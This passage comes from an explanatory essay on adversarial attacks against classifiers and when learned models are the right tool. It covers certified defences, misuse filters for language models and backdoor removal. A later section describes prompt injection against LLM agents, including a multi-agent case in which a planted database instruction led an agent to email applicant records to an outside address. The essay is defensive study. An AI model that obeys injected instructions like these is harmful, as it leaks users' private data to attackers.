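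The same thing can happen to real density models, though they are more complicated. A density model is also a code, in which an input takes −log₂ p(x) bits, up to a constant, so inputs that take fewer bits have higher density. A smooth picture with little detail takes few bits in almost any good code for photographs, even if it resembles nothing in the training data. The defender could also reject inputs with unusually high density, but an attacker can add noise to a simple image to bring its density into the normal range.

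A short argument by Florian Tramèr shows that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying attacked inputs correctly. Suppose a defender has a classifier with a detector that accepts every ordinary image. Whenever an attacker changes an image by up to ε, the system either gives the right answer or rejects the input. The defender can turn this into a classifier that never refuses:

1. Given any input, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
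2. Output the classifier's answer for that image.

If an attacker has moved an ordinary image by at most ε/2, the original is within the search range, so the search will find something. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system's answer for it must be right. A detector that works perfectly against changes of 8/255 therefore implies a perfectly robust classifier for changes of 4/255, although the search would take far too long to be practical. Anyone who announces a detector that greatly outperforms the best robust classifiers is implicitly claiming to have solved robust classification too, at least given unlimited computing, so a flaw in the test is a more likely explanation.

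Miller and colleagues are more optimistic about detection. They point out that an attacker can't simply make larger changes, which may fool the classifier more reliably but are also easier to notice. But they also report that a detector trained on known attacks performs poorly against different ones.

### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training can't rule out that a better attack will succeed, but certified defences prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer. Randomised smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), works with any classifier. The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common answer.

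Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The output then stays the same for any change whose ℓ₂ length is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the calculation of the distance to the nearest error. The proof also resembles that calculation. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some copies cross into regions with a different answer. The probability of answer A falls fastest if a flat boundary separates the regions, so the formula assumes that worst case. R is the distance at which the runner-up would catch up.

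Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 99% of noisy copies get one answer and 1% get another. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.58. No attack can alter the answer with a change shorter than that. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, three times the guaranteed radius. Guaranteeing the answer against that change with the same noise would require fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion to get a different answer.

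The defender couldn't confirm such a low rate by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that the true rate of other answers is below about 7 in 100,000, and that bound certifies a radius of 0.95. More noise would increase the radius, but it also hides the subject of the picture and lowers accuracy. Each certified answer also takes thousands of runs of the network instead of one.

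Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on the network's outputs. The one entry that RobustBench marks as verifiably robust, from 2020, provably classifies at least 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under any attack of up to 8/255. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true accuracy under such attacks lies between those two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the rate of an ordinary network. As with the certified MNIST classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined, such a proof shows that the network's answer stays the same when the image is altered, which is helpful only if the correct answer also stays the same.

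### Filters for requests to language models

Many of these problems also affect misuse filters, which are classifiers that read the requests sent to a language model, or its answers, and block harmful ones. Their attackers have no perturbation budget limiting how much they can change an input. The same request can take countless forms, so a small change in pixel values has no useful equivalent, and a proof about small changes would cover very few of the possible rewordings.

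Coverage of unfamiliar inputs therefore matters most. A developer can widen it by having a language model write many versions of both forbidden and permitted requests, much as image researchers train on synthetic pictures. It is uncertain how well such training generalizes to new kinds of variation. In experiments by Zimmerli and colleagues, networks trained on images with coloured masks could handle masks of new shapes but not of new colours.

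False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the rest blocks about 10,000 harmless requests to stop at most 100 harmful ones. Loosening the threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the filter easier for an attacker to evade.

Protecting a larger model may take a smaller share of the total computing used to train it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on text classifiers from the Pythia family of language models. The computing needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the size of the model. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training, or between 2.6 and 6 times given the uncertainty. However, Canale notes that in the same data, attacks improved faster with extra computing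 than adversarial training did. A 10% success rate also offers little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to get a harmful answer out of a language model that has learned to refuse. Increasing the model's size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters protected it strongly against an attack that needs a lot of computation, but left it almost as vulnerable to one that needs little. Since attackers can choose which attack to use, the larger model's safety depends largely on how well it resists the second one.

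Another option is to use more computation on each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make models considerably more robust if training has taught them to apply security rules to unfamiliar inputs. Doing better on ordinary inputs didn't guarantee that a model would be more robust to attack. The paper also cites concurrent work in which longer reasoning increased the risk when attackers could see the reasoning or the model acted on its own.

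Further training can remove a backdoor if the defender knows its trigger. In a pilot study, Canale planted a backdoor in models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor. Safety training without that knowledge failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

### Testing a defence with attackers who know it

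A defence may look strong only because it was tested with an unsuitable attack, as when flat regions stopped gradient descent against the PDF classifiers. A step with a random output can also mislead gradient descent. For this reason, RobustBench generally accepts only networks that have useful gradients, involve no randomness and run no search of their own while classifying. Croce and colleagues say that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, except for defences that come with a proof of robustness.

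Some defences within the rules have also turned out to be weaker than they seemed. The table shows three cases where researchers added a component to a network that was already robust. Someone later designed an attack for each that took the new component into account.

| Component added | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
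| Layer based on a differential equation | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the network by Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Every addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under the tailored attacks each network did slightly worse than it had without the addition. The attack on the first network used altered images made for the version without the addition. The attacks on MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a network's features, replaced the gradient of that step with an approximation. The mistaken impression that these additions help is easy to pass on, and Bunzel still lists the second network as the most robust, at 75.28%.

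*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist for such tests. Researchers should design attacks for the particular defence, try several different kinds, and run each one until it stops improving. AutoAttack automates part of this and needs no tuning. It combines two versions of projected gradient descent, a method that looks for the nearest boundary, and a random search that needs no gradient. According to *Auto-ART*, when AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 published defences, the reported robust accuracy of most was more than ten percentage points too high. Four defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2%.

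Automatic tests make it easy to expose a weak defence, but they also make the same search easier for attackers. Once everyone uses the same set of attacks, developers may end up choosing defences that happen to resist that set, just as a classifier can fit its training sample too closely. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and list the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each defence.

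Miller and colleagues object that testing against an attacker who knows everything can be too strict. They argue that an attacker may well obtain a copy of the classifier but is less likely to know every detail of a detector that runs alongside it. Secrecy can make an attack harder, but the defence then works only while the details stay secret, and an attacker who sees which inputs the system rejects can train a surrogate for the detector too.

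## When learning is the right tool

No known defence removes all of a classifier's blind spots, so the choice between learning and a fixed rule depends partly on how much the remaining ones matter. A photo album is still useful if a classifier misfiles a few pictures, but a malware filter may have failed completely if it lets through a single malicious file.

### A filter that misses one input in a thousand

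Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of malicious inputs in testing. That looks excellent, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If the attacker sends 1,000 different inputs, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The attacker can then reuse the input that worked until the owner changes the filter.

To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1%, the miss rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000 if the attacker gets 1,000 tries, and to about 1 in 100 million if the attacker gets a million. The owner would also struggle to confirm such rates. To be 95% sure that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 malicious inputs, the owner would have to test it on about 300,000 of them without a miss.

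Real tries aren't independent. A thousand small variations on one file may all fail for the same reason, which helps the defender. But an attacker who learns from each reply does better than one who guesses. For one filter in Lowd and Meek's experiments, test messages cut the number of words a spammer had to add from 149 to 20.

Tries may also cost money. Let p be the miss rate, c the cost of one try, v the gain each time a working input gets through, and n the number of times it works before the owner blocks it. The attacker needs 1/p tries on average to find a working input, so the attack makes a profit on average if

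n · v > c/p

If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working (p = 1/1,000), an attacker who pays one cent per try spends about $10 on average to find a working input. If every try also needs a new $5 account, the average rises to about $5,000. A defender can therefore discourage attacks without making the classifier more accurate, by making tries more expensive, blocking working inputs quickly, or limiting what an accepted input can do.

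### Questions to ask about a task

A developer who is considering a learned classifier can ask six questions:

- Who chooses the inputs? If nobody gains from an error, test accuracy is a reasonable forecast. If somebody does, that person influences which errors occur and how often.
- What does one error cost? Average accuracy is a good measure when many small errors simply add up, but not when one error can outweigh all the correct answers.
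- Does a written specification exist? A programmer can turn one into a fixed rule, and may be able to prove something about its worst case.
- How much feedback does an attacker get? A misuse filter on a public chatbot, for example, shows anyone who asks whether a request got through.
- How fast can the owner retrain the system? An attacker can reuse an error until then.
- Does something else guarantee the outcome? A database index with a bad prediction still finds the right record, because it checks the key.

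Even yes-or-no feedback can be enough for an attack. In *Security Theater*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) attacked classifiers for ten real datasets, knowing only which features they used and whether they accepted each input. One of their attacks starts from a few accepted inputs, changes them at random, and keeps the new versions that the classifier also accepts. It then blends pairs of these to produce many attack inputs. The classifiers were over 90% accurate, yet they accepted more than 95% of attack inputs on average. However, an attack that starts from legitimate inputs may produce nothing harmful, and a malware author has the harder task of getting a working program accepted.

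Deployed systems can also be harder to attack than experiments suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies report attacks on image classifiers that use fewer than 1,000 queries and succeed over 95% of the time, but finds such attacks less effective against real cloud services. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews documented cases and finds that real attackers tend to start by looking for a way to submit unlimited queries and see the results. Limiting queries or delaying answers makes this harder.

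Retraining shortens the time an attack keeps working. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is least practical against detectors that change over time. But McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues warn in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that if a system keeps learning while in use, an attacker can slowly push it in the wrong direction through its ordinary inputs. Retraining faster also leaves the owner less time to check the new data.

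### Reasons for caution

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had proposed so many learned intrusion detectors while network operators used hardly any. Most operators relied on signatures, which are written descriptions of known attacks.

Sommer and Paxson argued that learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. A developer who trains a detector on normal traffic and treats everything else as an attack assumes a closed world, in which the training data cover all normal behaviour. Real network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common, and each one can set off an alarm.

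Sommer and Paxson compared intrusion detection with tasks where learning had succeeded. An online shop loses little if it recommends the wrong book, and a spam filter does little harm if it misses one message. A false alarm from an intrusion detector, however, takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson didn't reject learning for intrusion detection, but they advised developers to choose a narrow task and to find out why a detector works before trusting it.

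Published tests can also make learned detectors look better than they are. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers on learned security systems from the field's four leading conferences. Every paper contained at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. In 73%, the researchers had trained the system with information that it wouldn't have in practice, for example by including malware newer than some of the samples used to test it. Unsuitable threat models, tests confined to the laboratory and misleading performance measures each affected more than half of the papers.

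Arp and colleagues contacted 135 researchers who had written the papers. The 49 who replied all agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the mistakes, and on average they admitted to 2.77. People who felt unfairly criticised may have been less likely to reply.

One experiment shows how such a mistake can hide a blind spot. Datasets of Android apps often combine harmless apps from Google's store with malicious ones from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then repeated the test with malicious apps from Google's store instead.

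| Detector | Malicious apps from | Accuracy | Malicious apps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Chinese stores | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| DREBIN | Google's store | 98.0% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS | Chinese stores | 97.2% | 88.3% |
| OPSEQS | Google's store | 94.8% | 73.4% |

One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, which a malware author could easily add. High accuracy can also offer little protection. In the second row, DREBIN was right about 98% of apps, but an attacker with five independent tries would have a 57% chance of getting malware past it.

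Arp and colleagues advise researchers to compare a learned system with simpler models and with methods that don't use learning, partly because a needlessly complex model enlarges the attack surface. When they tested a neural network designed to find flaws in program code, a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. These findings are about published research, and commercial products may be better or worse, but buyers should expect a learned security tool to be less accurate in use than published figures suggest.

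### Why learning can still be the better choice

A fixed rule needs a specification, and nobody can write a complete one for spam. Whether a message is spam depends partly on whether the recipient wanted it, and a list of words can't determine that. People who write rules by hand also generalise from the spam they have seen, usually from far fewer examples than a learned filter uses, so their rules have blind spots too.

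This is a good argument when no specification exists, because choosing learning then gives up no worst-case guarantee. The argument doesn't show that the learned filter is safe. If a single error would be a disaster, a hand-written filter and a learned one may both be unsuitable.

Ordinary spam filtering also does well on the other questions. A missed message wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, and spammers have to send so many messages that the filter's owner soon has examples to retrain on. If a spammer earns a hundredth of a cent per delivered message and spends $10 to find a wording that gets through, that wording must deliver 100,000 messages before the filter adapts for the spammer to break even.

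The same filter offers much less protection against a single carefully written email that asks a company's accountant to pay a false invoice. This attacker may gain thousands of dollars from one email and doesn't need to reuse the wording, so fast retraining doesn't help.

Phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords, fall somewhere in between. As Apruzzese (2022) pointed out in a conference talk, a phishing page becomes useless once it is on a blocklist, and many visitors never hand over a password. Phishers therefore need a steady supply of cheap pages that evade detection.

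### What real attackers do

Some security specialists doubt that the attacks researchers study are common in practice. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied pages from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used low-effort tricks known for decades.

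This sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it could have missed the best attacks. A successful gradient attack can make a classifier confident that a malicious input is harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that attackers may be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

They also describe a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last, so an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of skilled work.

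*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on intrusion detectors are impractical because outsiders can't see the model or easily query it. It also says that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without seeing or querying the model. Security researchers got malware past Cylance's product with a simple trick, adding text from a video game. These findings are a reason not to spend heavily on defences that only stop gradient attacks, but they don't make the classifier trustworthy. If simple tricks work, attackers can exploit blind spots more easily than much of the research assumes.

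Facebook's spam detector gives a better reason for confidence. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it has four layers that combine learned and fixed methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of tries, and only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. An attacker learns little from the final result because it is delayed and depends on several layers. This design makes attacks harder whatever the miss rate of the classifier at the end.

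The cost of an attack can also fall. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no obvious trait in common, not the optimisation. If software development gets cheaper, more attackers will be able to afford such a tool.

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2020) expects most attackers to ignore the model and target the ordinary software around it. Researchers have made a plastic turtle that a vision system mistakes for a gun, but an attacker who broke into the computer could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun". Schneier compares this with encryption, which attackers usually get around instead of breaking.

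Schneier also points out where the comparison fails. Machine learning has much weaker mathematical foundations than cryptography. Attacking a model through its ordinary inputs is also safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, and may be easier to repeat at scale. So even if the classifier isn't the weakest part of a system, it may give attackers a new option.

### Predictions with a fixed limit on the damage

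A system can benefit from learning without relying on it for safety. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) surveys methods that do well when a prediction is good and still have a worst-case guarantee when it is bad. Learned Bloom filters with a conventional backup are one example.

Searching a sorted list is the simplest case. A learned index can search outward from its predicted position in doubling steps, then repeatedly halve the range that must contain the entry. If the prediction is off by η positions, this takes at most about 2 log₂ η comparisons. For a million entries, ordinary binary search takes about 20 comparisons. A prediction that is off by 16 positions reduces this to about 8, while the worst possible prediction raises it to about 40, so an attacker who controlled the predictions could at most double the work.

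In other problems, using a prediction is riskier. Suppose skis cost $100 to buy or $1 a day to rent, and a skier doesn't know how long the season will last. A skier who rents for 100 days and then buys never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. But one who fully trusts a prediction of a short season, and so only ever rents, could pay any multiple of the lowest possible cost if the season runs long enough.

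Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii describe a compromise that uses a number λ between 0 and 1. If the prediction is more than 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ. Otherwise, the skier waits until day 100/λ to buy. With λ = 0.5, a skier who correctly expects a long season rents for 49 days and buys on day 50. This costs $149, compared with $100 for buying at once. If the season instead ends on day 50, renting throughout would have cost only $50. The table gives the limits as multiples of the lowest possible cost.

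| λ | Limit if the prediction is perfect | Limit however bad the prediction is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports that this trade-off is provably the best possible for ski rental, so no method can improve one limit without worsening the other. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) explains that some methods for other problems can jump from the good limit to the bad one after even a tiny prediction error.

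If an attacker controls the prediction, only the last column matters. Its lowest value is at λ = 1, where the skier ignores the prediction. So the method is useful when attackers rarely control the prediction and the owner can tolerate the worst case.

These guarantees limit costs, but they can't correct wrong answers, which are a malware filter's main problem. A developer can still limit the harm a wrong answer causes.

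### Language models that read untrusted text

Agents based on language models need such limits because they act on what they read. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model will process. For example, a job applicant could use invisible text in a CV to instruct the model to approve the application.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on this problem, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which mark the text as data so that the database never runs it. Language models have no such boundary between data and instructions, because they only predict the next token from all the text so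 far. Developers can train a model to prioritise genuine instructions, but the model can make mistakes about which instructions are genuine.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and advises them to assume that anyone who can get text into the model can use all of its tools. Developers should therefore restrict those tools with fixed rules outside the model. For instance, a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Developers who check logs of failed actions may spot attackers who are still refining an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

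*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into six designs. All six share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | Restriction on the agent | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Affect the choice, but only from within the user's request |
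| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change what an email says, but not add an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that one document |
| Dual model | The model with tools never sees untrusted text, and a second model without tools reads it | Corrupt the information that the second model extracts |
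| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads any untrusted text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect an earlier database query, but not the reply directly |

In one example of map-reduce, an agent looks through files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A model classifies each file, and an attacker can still fool it. But this only adds an item to the email, which the attacker could also do by planting a real invoice. The classifier's blind spots remain, but they are much less useful to an attacker.

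These designs are less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model.

CaMeL, a 2025 system, combines several of these restrictions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as using one model to turn the user's request into a plan and a second model, without tools, to process the untrusted data. An ordinary program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks fixed rules before every action. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to see it.

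Such rules also stop some harmless actions. Fixed restrictions of this general kind have reduced the share of tasks that agents complete on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, by up to 30%. However, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an agent without CaMeL.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the records to an outside address. A coordinating agent had the records summarised. Neither agent followed the planted instruction, but the coordinator included the summary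 in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent the data to the outside address as well as to Julie.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. At a 0.2% success rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Agents with separate channels completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the most capable models. The researchers tested this version without rules about data, so an injection could still have changed what a message said.

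### Photographs, malware and payments

The answers to the six questions differ widely between three common uses of classifiers.

| | Sorting photographs | Screening malware | Authorising payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs? | The album's owner | Malware authors, among others | Customers, and thieves posing as them |
| Cost of one error | A misplaced picture | Possibly a whole network | At most the payment limit |
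| Written specification | None | Only for known files | For balances and limits, but not for fraud |
| Feedback to an attacker | No attacker | Unlimited, if the attacker has a copy of the filter | Approved or declined |
| Retraining | Not urgent | Fast for known samples | Slow, because reports of fraud arrive late |
| Other guarantee | The owner can move the picture | Limits on which programs can run | Limits, extra checks and refunds |

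Learning is the right tool for a private photo album, and the classifier doesn't need to be robust to attacks because nobody alters the images to fool it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) advises companies to weigh the likelihood and rate of attacks against the accuracy that robust models lose. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right, while the most robust one gets 93.7% of unaltered images and 73.7% of attacked ones right. If all errors are equally bad and every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, the robust one is better only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. If a website used the same classifier to block forbidden pictures, uploaders would choose the inputs and could push the share of altered images above that threshold.

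Malware screening is much less suited to learning. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can test files in private for as long as necessary, with little effort per try. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that such an attacker may not need gradients, and could make random changes and keep whichever works best. But there is no specification of what makes a file malicious, and signatures miss new files, so removing the learned filter would let more ordinary malware through. It makes sense to keep the filter as one layer and get the guarantee by restricting what programs can run or reach. A cash machine runs only a few programs, so its owner can allow those and block everything else. An office laptop has to run new software, so its owner may have to limit what an unfamiliar program can reach.

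When checking payments, fixed rules should decide whether an account has enough money and whether a payment is under the limit, because these questions have exact answers. A learned classifier can help judge whether the person paying is a thief, which has no exact answer. Suppose thieves pay $10 for each stolen card, the classifier misses 1 fraudulent payment in 1,000, and a fixed rule limits each card to $500. Thieves would spend about $10,000 on cards to find a kind of payment that gets through, and it would have to work at least 21 times before they made a profit. Without the limit, a single large payment could cover the cost.

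The bank has to notice the pattern before then, which may be difficult. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists delayed feedback and changing behaviour among the main challenges for fraud detectors, and says researchers haven't studied attacks on such business systems enough to know how serious those attacks are. Until researchers know this, a bank can use a learned classifier to hold suspicious payments for another check, but shouldn't let it approve a payment that the fixed rules forbid.
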